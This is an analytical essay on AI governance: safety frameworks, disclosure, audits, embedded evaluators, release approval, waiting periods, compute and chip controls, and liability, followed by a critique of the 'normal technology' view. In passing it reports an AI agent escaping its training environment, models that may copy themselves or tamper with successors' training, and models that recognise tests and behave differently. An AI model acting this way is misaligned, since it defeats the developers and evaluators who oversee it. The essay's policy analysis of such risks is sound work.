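# Can Regulation and Industry Self-Restraint Durably Govern Powerful AI Short of Superintelligence?

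## What it would mean to govern powerful AI durably

Artificial intelligence (AI) governance consists of the laws, company policies and international agreements that shape how people build and use AI systems. *Advanced AI Governance*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers proposals that range in severity from safety practices inside laboratories to licensing to temporary or permanent pauses on development. Much of the debate concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta.

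Some companies now aim to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, increasingly names it as the goal, and Microsoft has its own version, called "Humanist Superintelligence". Yet some of the people in charge of such projects doubt that anyone could control the result. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, recently wrote that it is hard to imagine humanity keeping control alongside a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people in every field, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. One response would be to keep using very capable AI but rely on rules to hold it below superintelligence and contain the harm it can do. It is unclear whether rules could do this for decades or only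 until something else replaces them.

### Where powerful AI ends and superintelligence begins

Powerful AI here means AI that matches or beats experts in many fields and can act on its own, but is not superintelligent. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, uses the phrase more narrowly, for a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, can work alone on a task for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. His worries about such a system include hostile behaviour by the AI itself, terrorists using it to kill on a large scale, a government or company using it to seize power, and mass unemployment. None of these requires full superintelligence, so stopping short of it would not remove the need for rules.

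The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea of superintelligence in 1965, writing of an "ultraintelligent machine" that would outdo people in every intellectual activity and be the last invention they ever needed to make. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its current name in a 2014 book, as *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) recounts. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, gives an unusually concrete definition. It reserves the word for a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and that does so perhaps ten times faster. It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the lower end of the scale, as roughly the ability of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Powerful AI falls in the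 wide range between the two, which includes systems that perform at expert level across a broad set of tasks.

One reason people dispute the upper edge of the band is that intelligence, on the measure Genewein and colleagues borrow, is a continuum. The Legg-Hutter score averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, with more weight on the simpler ones, and no point on it marks where a system becomes "super". Genewein and colleagues accept a loose threshold, which is workable for research, but a legislator who wants to ban systems above the threshold needs a precise one.

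Abilities are also uneven. The same system may surpass every human at one task and fail at another that a child finds easy, so whether it counts as AGI depends on which tasks the judge picks. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that one well-known framework put frontier language models at the lowest level of AGI, while a group of 33 authors using a battery of psychological tests found a "jagged" profile, strong in knowledge and very weak in long-term memory. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) notes that other researchers maintain AGI has already arrived. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) attributes a good part of the apparent disagreement about when AGI will come to differences over what counts as AGI.

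"Human level" has no fixed reference point, because people differ in education and in the tools they can use. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) develops this objection at length. People can also do more as their tools improve, including AI, so Genewein and colleagues pin their comparison to 2010 technology.

The US government has added to the confusion over the word "superintelligence". On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), an executive order that requires federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence", or "SI", instead of "artificial intelligence". *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that SI means whatever US law already defines as AI. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of goals that people give them,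 so it plausibly includes an ordinary spam filter. Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a definition for Congress, and California's governor ordered state agencies to keep the old term. The AI industry still uses "superintelligence", one word in lower case, in its older sense. Senator Bernie Sanders presumably meant that sense when he called in early December for a ban on superintelligence, but a statute would now have to specify which meaning applies.

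### What AI can do in late 2026

AI systems now produce results that few specialists could match, above all in fields where a computer can check the work. Genewein and colleagues list a proof about when solutions to the forced Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow break down; a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture on the limits of quantum computers; and a single batch of hundreds of mathematical manuscripts. In software, AI has translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks, and has found, confirmed and drafted patches for nearly a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel that would let a local user gain extra privileges. Attackers can use the same skill. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". Developers' control over their systems is also imperfect.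 Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that an AI agent got out of the closed environment where OpenAI was training it, and that the company responded in September by halting work on its strongest models for a time. Powerful AI already exists in at least mathematics, programming and computer security, so a regime to govern it would apply to present systems as well as future ones.

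### In force, obeyed, effective

A regime, meaning a set of rules and the bodies that apply them, is durable if for decades its rules stay in force, the people they bind keep obeying them, and the rules keep controlling the risk they were written to address. A regime can meet one of these conditions without meeting another.

Whether a rule stays in force depends on law and politics. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), on 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than fifteen months later. In a subsequent order (govinfo, 2025), Trump described Biden's policy as an "attempt to paralyze this industry". The election of a new president was enough to end the 2023 order, whether or not companies had complied with it or new technology had made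 it outdated.

The renaming order is an example of a rule that is in force but only partly obeyed. Complying takes almost no effort, and the president outranks the officials concerned. Even so, more than two months later, Giella found that a State Department page on an AI supply-chain initiative used both names, and that half of the twelve research projects in an Energy Department announcement had "AI" in their descriptions. Agencies had mostly complied, and some of the lapses are just project titles, so they should not be given too much weight. But limits on AI capability would be harder to comply with, because companies would have to give up something they value a great deal. Some current commitments also carry no stated penalty. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) observed this of the accord that technology executives signed at the White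 House in September.

Rules can also stop controlling a risk even while everyone obeys them. Suppose a law capped training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at today's level and every developer complied, but algorithms kept improving. Genewein and colleagues put the gain at about threefold a year over the past decade and cite a newer estimate of about sixfold, so each year a developer needs only a third, or a sixth, of the operations to reach the same performance. After five years at the slower rate, a developer could stay within the cap and train a model that would require 243 times as much compute with today's methods. At the faster rate, the figure is nearly 7,800. These numbers probably overstate the drift under a real cap, since researchers find better algorithms partly by running large experiments, which the cap would restrict, but the cap would still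 become weaker every year unless it was tightened.

Falling costs also weaken rules by multiplying the number of people a regulator has to watch. Genewein and colleagues assume that the compute cost of running a fixed AI workload drops fourfold a year, which they call conservative. A job that costs $1 billion today would then cost about a quarter of a million dollars in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They warn that the actual decline may be smaller. Even a much slower decline would be a problem for a regime that binds only a handful of rich companies, because buyers not covered by the rules would eventually be able to afford the abilities that justified them.

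### Why duration matters

A small yearly risk of failure adds up. If a regime has the same probability *p* of failing each year, and the years are independent, its chance of surviving *n* years is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The figures below illustrate that formula and are not estimates for any actual regime.

| Chance of failure each year | Survives 5 years | Survives 20 years | Survives 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
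| 5% | 77% | 36% | 8% |
| 2% | 90% | 67% | 36% |
| 1% | 95% | 82% | 61% |

A regime with a 5% risk of failing each year would more likely than not be gone within two decades, although the government would probably see nothing wrong for the first several years. To have a 90% chance of lasting 20 years, the regime's yearly risk must be no more than about 0.5%.

The three senses of durability make this harder, because a regime that fails in any of them has failed. If repeal, disobedience and loss of effect each have an independent 2% chance of occurring each year, the regime has about a 30% chance of lasting 20 years. In practice the risks would not be independent, since widespread cheating, for example, makes repeal more likely. Where failures tend to occur together, the chance of lasting 20 years is somewhat higher.

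The assumption of a constant yearly risk is also doubtful. Institutions often become harder to remove as people build careers and habits around them, which would lower the risk over time, but cheaper computing and better algorithms would raise it. If the yearly risk began at 1% and rose by one percentage point every year, the chance of surviving 20 years would be about 10%.

The formula also treats the first failure as final. This is easy to miss, but I think it matters more than any of the points above.

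Most regulation can recover from failure. Legislators repair a lapsed law, and a regulator that failed to prevent one accident tightens the rules before the next. The formula fits AI only if a single failure could do irreversible damage, for example if a developer used a gap in regulation to build a superintelligence that people could not control. Someone who thinks failures will be recoverable can accept a much higher yearly risk than someone who does not.

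### Ending a regime and losing one

A regime is transitional if its makers intend to replace it within a few years, or if it is bound to be replaced whatever they intend. Such a regime doesn't need to last 50 years, only until its replacement. With a 5% yearly risk of failure, it has a 77% chance of surviving a five-year term.

OpenAI's latest proposal is designed to be transitional. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. The proposal therefore concerns how far and how fast AI should exceed human ability, and would not necessarily keep it below superintelligence.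 Constantin noted that Altman and Brockman did not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Amodei also favours provisional rules, but his would start out limited and become stronger if the evidence supported it.

A transitional regime succeeds if it keeps working until the condition its makers set for ending it is met, and fails if it ends or stops working before then. Ending it deliberately doesn't make it a success. Trump revoked Biden's order because he considered the policy harmful to the industry, not because the risks that had prompted it were gone, so the order failed by its makers' standard even though its removal was an improvement by his. Capability limits would invite the same dispute. A company might raise a limit because it has proved its safeguards or because a rival is catching up, and in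 either case it will announce that the time has come. Outsiders can tell which reason applies only if someone wrote the condition down beforehand and someone other than the company judges whether it holds.

Four positions on the question follow from different views of these matters:

1. Ordinary regulation can govern AI indefinitely, because AI is a "normal technology" that societies can adapt to at a manageable pace.

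2. Governance should slow the growth of AI capabilities to buy time for safety work, and need last only as long as that work requires.

3. Only a limit that states agree on and enforce internationally would last, because companies and countries that hold back alone will yield to competition.

4. No limit will hold against the incentives to break it, or, in a different version of the view, none should be permanent, because the benefits of going further are too great to renounce for good.

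## The main governance instruments and how they work

The four positions disagree mainly about how much the same instruments can achieve. Companies already apply some of them voluntarily, a few have become law in US states, and the most demanding exist only as proposals. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of US state and foreign rules, found that measures close to existing industry practice have become law, while the strictest bills have failed to gain support.

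### Safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. These policies consist largely of if-then rules. The company names a dangerous ability, such as giving a novice serious help with a biological weapon, and designs tests for it. If a new model crosses the threshold, the company must have particular safeguards in place before releasing the model or, in some cases, before training it further. The safeguards might be filters on questions about pathogens, or better protection for the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that a thief would need to run a copy.

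Under a voluntary framework, the same company writes the thresholds, runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether to delay release. If it breaks its own rule, it may damage its reputation, but no regulator steps in, and it can also rewrite the rule. The framework therefore depends on executives who will hold back a finished product because of a bad test result.

Legislators could have a regulator enforce these policies, as Anthropic (2026) proposed in June in its *Advanced AI Framework*. Each large developer would have to write, publish and follow a safety framework, and name the executive responsible for it. The developer would also have to certify its compliance every year, and would face civil penalties for material misrepresentation.

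Management-based regulation requires each firm to study its own hazards, write a plan to control them and follow it, while inspectors check the plan and the records. Other kinds of regulation tell firms which methods to use or set a result they must achieve, such as a maximum level of emissions. Food processors in many countries, for example, must identify the points where contamination could enter and monitor those points. In a 2003 paper, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese and the political scientist David Lazer argued that management-based regulation suits industries where firms differ too much for a single rule and where the regulator can't easily measure the outcome. The second condition fits AI very well, since nobody can count the catastrophes a developer has prevented. The drawback is that the firm knows far more than the inspector, so it can write a plan that looks impressive but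 does nothing to control the hazards.

Even a plan written in good faith covers only the dangers its writers thought of. Tests can also miss some of a model's abilities. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) lists "evaluation awareness" among the limits of current testing, meaning that a model may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

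### Disclosure and incident reports

Disclosure duties give outsiders some of the information that a framework leaves inside the company. Anthropic's proposal would apply to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and a "system card" describing tests and results whenever they released a materially more capable model. They would also have to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days of discovering them. The agency could seek fines for missing reports, and the fines would rise with repeated violations and with the company's global revenue.

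What developers must report depends on how an incident is defined. Anthropic would count loss of control over a model only if it caused death or bodily injury. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Frontier Act* (2026), a bill from July, has almost the same list of incidents but counts any loss of control. An escape like the one that led OpenAI to pause training in September would presumably be reportable under the bill. Under Anthropic's wording, it would be reportable only if someone had been hurt, or if the model had used deception to get around its developer's controls in a way that materially raised the risk of catastrophe. The broader definition seems clearly better for a regulator that wants to learn from near misses, although it would produce more paperwork about trivial ones.

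Only employees know most of the relevant facts, so Anthropic's proposal includes anonymous internal reporting channels and a ban on retaliation against whistleblowers. A reporting duty doesn't help when the company has failed to notice an incident. Reports also come after the event, which is tolerable for a stolen password but less so for a fast-spreading attack.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that disclosure was the right first step. In 2023 and 2024, he says, nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules would probably have missed them. Disclosure would provide the evidence for more precise laws later. By June 2026, he thought the risks were clear enough to justify binding rules.

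### Audits and embedded evaluators

In an ordinary audit, an outside organisation reviews a company's documents and tests its models on a schedule. OpenAI has recommended the approach of an Illinois bill that calls for such audits every year, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Under Anthropic's June proposal, the auditor would see the unredacted risk report, use the company's most capable models and question staff. The auditor would then publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the company's risk estimate.

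Timing is a weakness of this method. Apollo Research points out that, until recently, outsiders often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. By then employees may have been using it for months, and a misaligned model could already have started unauthorised copies of itself or tampered with its successor's training. Apollo adds that final testing could not have caught this year's Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. The point about timing holds even though Apollo has an interest in it, as it is preparing to sell its services as an embedded evaluator.

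An embedded evaluator works inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes the job as watching models develop during training, following decisions about them, talking to staff and checking whether the company keeps its safety commitments. In October the company gave this access to a team from METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models. Sizov (2026), in the Ukrainian article *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, reported that six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools, and that Anthropic compared the arrangement to regulators placing resident examiners in large banks. METR will publish its findings. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can demand redactions in a few preset categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR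 may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

These are strong terms for a voluntary arrangement, but METR lacks the legal authority of a bank examiner. It can publish a warning but cannot stop a training run. There are also no agreed standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report.

Financial independence is harder to secure. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture for another of its evaluation teams, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in the field over five years. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, noted that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) listed financial independence among the things an evaluator needs. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on one client, but a small evaluator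 with one paying customer would have a reason to be lenient. A company could also choose the most lenient evaluator. To counter this, Anthropic's June proposal would have the government rate evaluators on their rigour and allow it to assign the best ones to developers at random.

Embedded evaluators may still come to think like the staff they work with, a known problem in bank supervision. They also can't find a flaw that neither they nor the staff know how to look for.

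### Approval before release

Approval gives an outsider the power to block a model's release. Amodei's June proposal is based on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator of aircraft. A developer that trained a model above a compute threshold would submit it to a qualified third party for testing in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The tester could be a government agency or a private body that the government authorises and inspects. If the results showed unacceptable risk, the government could block or reverse the release. OpenAI's proposal, published eight days earlier, did not let the evaluator block deployment, a difference that the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats as central.

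The detailed text is milder than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner may not carry passengers until the FAA has certified its design. In the main option that Anthropic sets out, a developer needs no certificate. An agency reviews the published reports and acts if it finds one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed or published the required reports and evaluations.

- The evaluator was unqualified, or had an interest in the result.

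- The evaluator had too little time or access.

- The developer's own assessment or the evaluator's found a significant remaining risk of catastrophe.

The agency could then fine the developer, bar it from releasing further models until it fixed the problem or, in extreme cases, make it restrict a model already in use. Anthropic also suggests several possible checks on the agency, including one that would forbid it to act on its own judgement of the risk. This would protect companies against a vindictive or politically motivated regulator, which is a reasonable worry. But if a competent evaluator wrongly passed a dangerous model, the agency would have no grounds for stopping it.

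Amodei has since gone further, writing in his November essay that he wants government to be able to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as commercial releases (Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). That would cover the period between the end of training and release, when a company may use a powerful model internally.

Approval needs a standard for what counts as safe enough. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that none exists, because nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a convincing case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Decisions would therefore rest on contestable judgement under heavy commercial pressure, and companies might carry on as before with official approval. He also objects that requiring approval for models does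 nothing about research insights stolen from the company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes for the same organisation, the AI Futures Project, and accepts much of this, but still wants government to hold the power because otherwise companies would weigh the public's risks themselves. Lifland's comparison is more useful to a legislator, who has to choose between government and companies even though both are flawed judges of safety.

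An agency with these powers also has to decide how quickly to use them. Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite's *Responsive Regulation* (1992) gives the classic answer, a pyramid with persuasion at the base, then warnings, fines and prosecution, and loss of the licence to operate at the top. The regulator starts at the bottom and moves up only if the firm fails to cooperate. Most cases end near the bottom because the firm knows the regulator can go higher.

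The escalating fines Anthropic proposes follow this pattern, as does its suggestion that governments begin with lighter rules and revisit them. But two of the theory's assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI. The first is that the harshest penalty is a believable threat. A government that relies on a developer for its own cyber defence may not dare to shut it down. The second is that the regulator can tolerate a firm's first offence, since it learns how cooperative the firm is from the firm's response. If the first offence could do irreversible harm, the regulator would have to start with much harsher measures.

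### Waiting periods

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds what he calls a speed limit. After training a significantly more capable model, a developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait. This is meant to keep recursive self-improvement from producing models faster than people can test them. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) observed that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, well short of what Amodei wants in law. Anthropic's staff can still use the model for safety and security work during that time. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, notes that Amodei describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

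A rule like this needs a clear starting point. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes one design. The developer sends an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model's weights, and the wait starts that day. Any change to the weights changes the fingerprint, so the developer can't test one version and use another. The wait might begin at 10 days and rise to 90. It would apply once any version of a model was substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait. In an emergency, such as when a harmful model was already loose, the auditor could release one named version early to fight it. The penalty for wrongly claiming that a model is exempt is undecided.

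Someone still has to judge what "substantially more capable" means and check which model the engineers are actually using. Checking this probably requires evaluators on site or access to the company's logs.

A waiting period can also delay progress only so much, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran the rule through the AI Futures Project's forecasting model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Lifland, using the project's modelling, estimated that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. The two results are not independent, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his are. Still, a short wait seems unlikely to produce a long delay while the older model remains available.

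### Training compute and chips

Most of these duties need a trigger, and training compute is popular because people can calculate it before training begins. For a typical language model the number of operations is roughly

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. A model with 200 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens needs about 1.8 × 10²⁵ operations. An inspector can check the figure against the hardware by multiplying the number of chips by their speed, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the length of the run.

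That model would exceed Anthropic's proposed trigger of 10²⁵ but not California's of 10²⁶. When Anthropic endorsed the California bill, it called the higher figure an acceptable starting point but warned that some powerful models might fall below it. Training compute only loosely predicts what a model can do.

Legislators could also turn the trigger into a cap, so that nobody could train a larger model without permission. Lifland and his colleagues prefer to cap the compute that companies spend on AI research, which would restrict experiments as well as final training runs. Either cap would need regular tightening as algorithms improved, and inspectors who could find large data centres and order them to stop.

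Control of chip supply can support a cap or work alone. It is feasible because production depends on very few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, and only ASML in the Netherlands sells the machines that print their finest features. Under export controls, a seller must get a licence before shipping a chip above a certain performance to a restricted country, and the government can fine or prosecute a seller that ships without one. Officials must then find out where the chip went. One method is to have the chip reply to signals from a server at a known location. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,500 kilometres of the server.

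A customer can avoid chip export controls by renting chips in a foreign data centre. It can also steal a finished model, or copy much of its ability through distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Amodei wants action against all three alongside the export controls. Mowshowitz (2026), *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, identifies the chip measures Amodei backs as three bills now before Congress.

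### Liability and insurance

Under liability, a person harmed by an AI system can sue, and a court decides whether the developer must pay. Amodei, whom Mowshowitz quotes, wants companies to pay in proportion to their fault when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulation. Because compliance would not protect them, companies would have a reason to fix dangers that the regulator has overlooked.

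The main limit of liability is that a company can't pay out more than it has, which the economist Steven Shavell described in 1986 as the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $50 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage, and could remove the risk for $1 billion. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the precaution is worth buying. But the owners can lose at most $50 billion, so their expected loss is only $500 million, and they save money by doing nothing. Mowshowitz and Amodei both conclude that liability has to work alongside regulation. Liability also requires a victim who can trace the harm to a particular model, which would be difficult after an anonymous cyberattack.

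An insurer that has to pay for an AI company's accidents has reason to inspect the company, demand precautions and raise the premium if it finds problems. But it needs a record of past losses to set a sensible premium, and none exists for AI catastrophes. It will also cap its payouts, so the policy won't fully cover the largest losses.

### One model from plan to incident

Suppose a country enacts all of this, including a 60-day wait and the power to block training and release. A company called Norland, with $3 billion in annual AI revenue, plans to train a model called Tern, with 2 trillion parameters, on 50 trillion tokens. The training would take 6 × 10²⁶ operations, so every duty applies, but it is below the national ceiling of 10²⁷. Norland already owns its 100,000 chips, so export controls don't affect it, but they do affect a foreign rival that wants to buy as many.

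Norland must assess the risks before training starts. The embedded evaluators read the plan and report that protection of the weights is behind schedule. The agency could forbid the run, but it tries persuasion first, and Norland spends January fixing the problem. Training starts on 2 February and takes 87 days at 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second per chip and 40% efficiency.

On 1 May Norland files Tern's fingerprint with the auditor. Its engineers keep using the old model to help design the next one. Meanwhile, testers find that Tern can give a novice real help with a toxin. This crosses a threshold in Norland's safety framework, so the company builds a filter. The waiting period ends on 30 June, and Norland's research team starts using Tern. In July an outside evaluator judges the safeguards against hacking too weak. The agency blocks the release until Norland improves them, and Tern goes on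 sale in August with a system card.

On 4 October Norland discovers that criminals have used Tern to shut down a hospital network. They had split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless, a method no test had covered. Norland has until 19 October to report the attack if it counts as a critical incident, but its lawyers argue that the damage was too small to qualify. The evaluators disagree and publish their view. The agency orders Norland to restrict the functions involved and fines it for reporting late. The hospital sues and has to show that a careful company would have foreseen the method. Norland can't rely on the agency's approval alone as a defense. Its insurer pays up to the policy limit and doubles the premium.

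In November a firm with 40 employees trains a small model on Tern's answers, using 5 × 10²⁴ operations. Norland notices the unusual traffic and reports it. But the firm is below both the compute and the revenue thresholds, so the agency's requirements for a safety framework, testing and a waiting period don't apply to it. A victim could still sue the firm, but could recover only as much as the firm is worth.

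## The view that ordinary regulation can govern AI indefinitely

The best-known case for ordinary regulation is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), which Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, wrote for Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, that its largest effects will take decades to arrive, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word doesn't imply that AI is minor. They offer this picture of AI as the median outcome and attach no probability to it. They don't predict what comes after the world of advanced AI they describe. They claim that no end point is in sight, which is weaker than claiming that the same rules would work forever.

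### The argument from slow adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor separate stages that people tend to lump together as AI progress. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns the methods into products. People and organisations then have to adopt the products and change how they work to benefit from them. A breakthrough can suddenly speed up invention without speeding up the later stages much.

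Proponents of this view cite electricity as their main precedent. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electric power barely raised measured productivity. Factory owners gained little from it until they redesigned their buildings around the production line and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

AI meets similar delays where mistakes can do serious harm. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, needed only hours to become better than any human. Self-driving cars also improved through repeated practice and correction, but they took more than two decades because they practised on real roads and each expansion had to be safe. Many organisations also rely on unwritten knowledge. Most high-risk sectors already have regulators, whose rules apply whether or not a product contains AI.

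The spread of chatbots seems to contradict the claim that AI adoption is slow. About 40% of US adults adopted generative AI within two years of the first mass-market product, while personal computers reached only 20% in three years. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that computers were expensive, and that the figures ignore how many hours people spend using each technology. These objections are fair and make the comparison unreliable, but they don't show that adoption is slow.

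Their newer evidence is better. In his keynote at a machine-learning conference, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) described tests of models that three leading companies had released over about two years. Accuracy rose sharply, but reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. An AI agent with 70% accuracy might succeed every time at the same 70% of its tasks, and a business could safely use it for those. Or it might fail unpredictably at any task 30% of the time, which would make it close to useless without supervision. The benchmarks that Narayanan's team examined would give both agents the same score.

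If adoption is slow, regulators have time to watch a new use of AI spread, learn what goes wrong and write rules for it, so nobody has to foresee every danger when a developer trains a model. This view therefore treats most failures as recoverable, and a regulatory regime could fail often and still last for decades.

### Why the regime needs no capability limit

A cautious government might want to limit AI capabilities even if adoption were slow. Narayanan and Kapoor's case against such a limit depends on distinguishing intelligence from power, which they define as the ability to change one's environment. They argue that modern people have far more power than their distant ancestors, despite having almost the same biology, because they have better knowledge and tools. In their view, AI is another tool, so people who use it become more capable as it improves.

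Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing indefinitely. The worry is that more capable systems will gain more power and then escape human control. People who expect superintelligence mostly doubt that anyone can stop more capable systems from gaining power, so they try to ensure that very powerful AI has good aims. Narayanan and Kapoor would instead limit the power that people give AI systems. A company can restrict an agent to the files it needs, monitor its actions, make them reversible and install automatic cut-offs. Firms will do much of this voluntarily, they think, because badly controlled AI makes costly mistakes, and regulation can compel the rest.

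A capability limit would therefore target the wrong variable, and there would be no obvious level at which to set it. *At a glance*, the pair's annotated list of their essays, summarises one from May 2025 as arguing that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts. They reject a sudden takeoff for a similar reason. After a laboratory passes a milestone, other people still have to build products, run trials and reorganise workplaces. They add that many tasks leave little room to do better than people already do, and that no amount of intelligence will predict the exact weather a year ahead.

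Narayanan does want to limit how much authority people hand to AI. He said in July that if AI systems owned companies and hired and fired people, the consequences for human dignity and democracy would already be catastrophic, even if the systems had the aims their makers intended. Regulation would have to enforce that limit, and competition could erode it too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a firm whose staff must approve every AI decision will either start rubber-stamping or lose business to a less careful rival. Their preferred controls cost less than approving every decision, but a rival could still save money by dropping them.

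They answer that regulation ended similar races in older industries, from steamboats to aviation, by making companies pay for accidents. They concede that this hasn't worked for social media, where harms are very hard to trace to a product. Anonymous cyberattacks present the same problem.

### Resilience instead of restriction

For catastrophic risks, the pair recommend resilience, meaning society's ability to absorb a shock and keep working. They illustrate it with phishing, the use of deceptive emails to steal passwords. A request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether it is for marketing or fraud, so a model's safeguards will either obstruct honest users or miss criminals. Email filters, safer browsers and staff training work no matter who or what wrote the message. For biological weapons, they would put the checks where people buy dangerous materials and order synthetic DNA.

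The alternative, which they call nonproliferation, is to restrict who may build or obtain powerful AI, for instance through licences or a ban on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They expect it to fail because the necessary knowledge is widespread and training is getting cheaper, so governments would need ever harsher measures to maintain it.

They also think it would do harm while it lasted. If only a few companies are allowed to build advanced AI, everyone else depends on them, and only their employees have the deep access that some safety research requires. A flaw in one widely used model would expose every product built on it, much as computer worms in the 2000s exploited the world's reliance on Microsoft Windows. Defenders would lose tools for finding holes in their own software, while a determined attacker could still train a model illegally. And if the weights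 of a restricted model leaked, society would be poorly protected because it had neglected its defences.

Most of the policies Narayanan and Kapoor list under resilience would be useful on any view of AI, including support for a free press, more technical expertise in government, early warning systems and help for defenders who want to use AI. Others, such as promoting competition and open model releases, would help if AI is a normal technology but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend pursuing these policies cautiously and being ready to change course. But nobody can recall an open-weight model after its release, so open releases remove some of the freedom to change course that the strategy depends on.

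### What the authors changed in 2026

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (May 2026), the journalist Derek Thompson asked whether AI really is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* According to them, Thompson accepted that AI would change the labour market slowly but thought its dangers justified stopping companies from selling some products.

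The reply treats an intervention as more "extraordinary" if it acts on anticipated harms instead of demonstrated ones, if it burdens people other than the wrongdoers, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking. Amodei's proposed power to block releases would meet the first two criteria but not the third if Congress passed it. The pair argue that more extraordinary measures need a stronger justification, and that governments have misjudged whether such measures were justified before. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software for fear that criminals would use it. Courts and officials later undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

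The May essay keeps the main thesis but makes some important concessions. Slow adoption does not protect anyone from attackers, who can cause harm without reorganising a workplace. Narayanan and Kapoor say they always made separate arguments about jobs and misuse. But the 2025 essay said that the speed of progress in AI methods was not directly relevant to AI's impacts, and it plainly is relevant to misuse. They now warn that AI might upset the balance between attackers and defenders, with schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk, and say that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

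Their positions on the instruments described earlier are now roughly as follows.

| Instrument | Narayanan and Kapoor's position |
|---|---|
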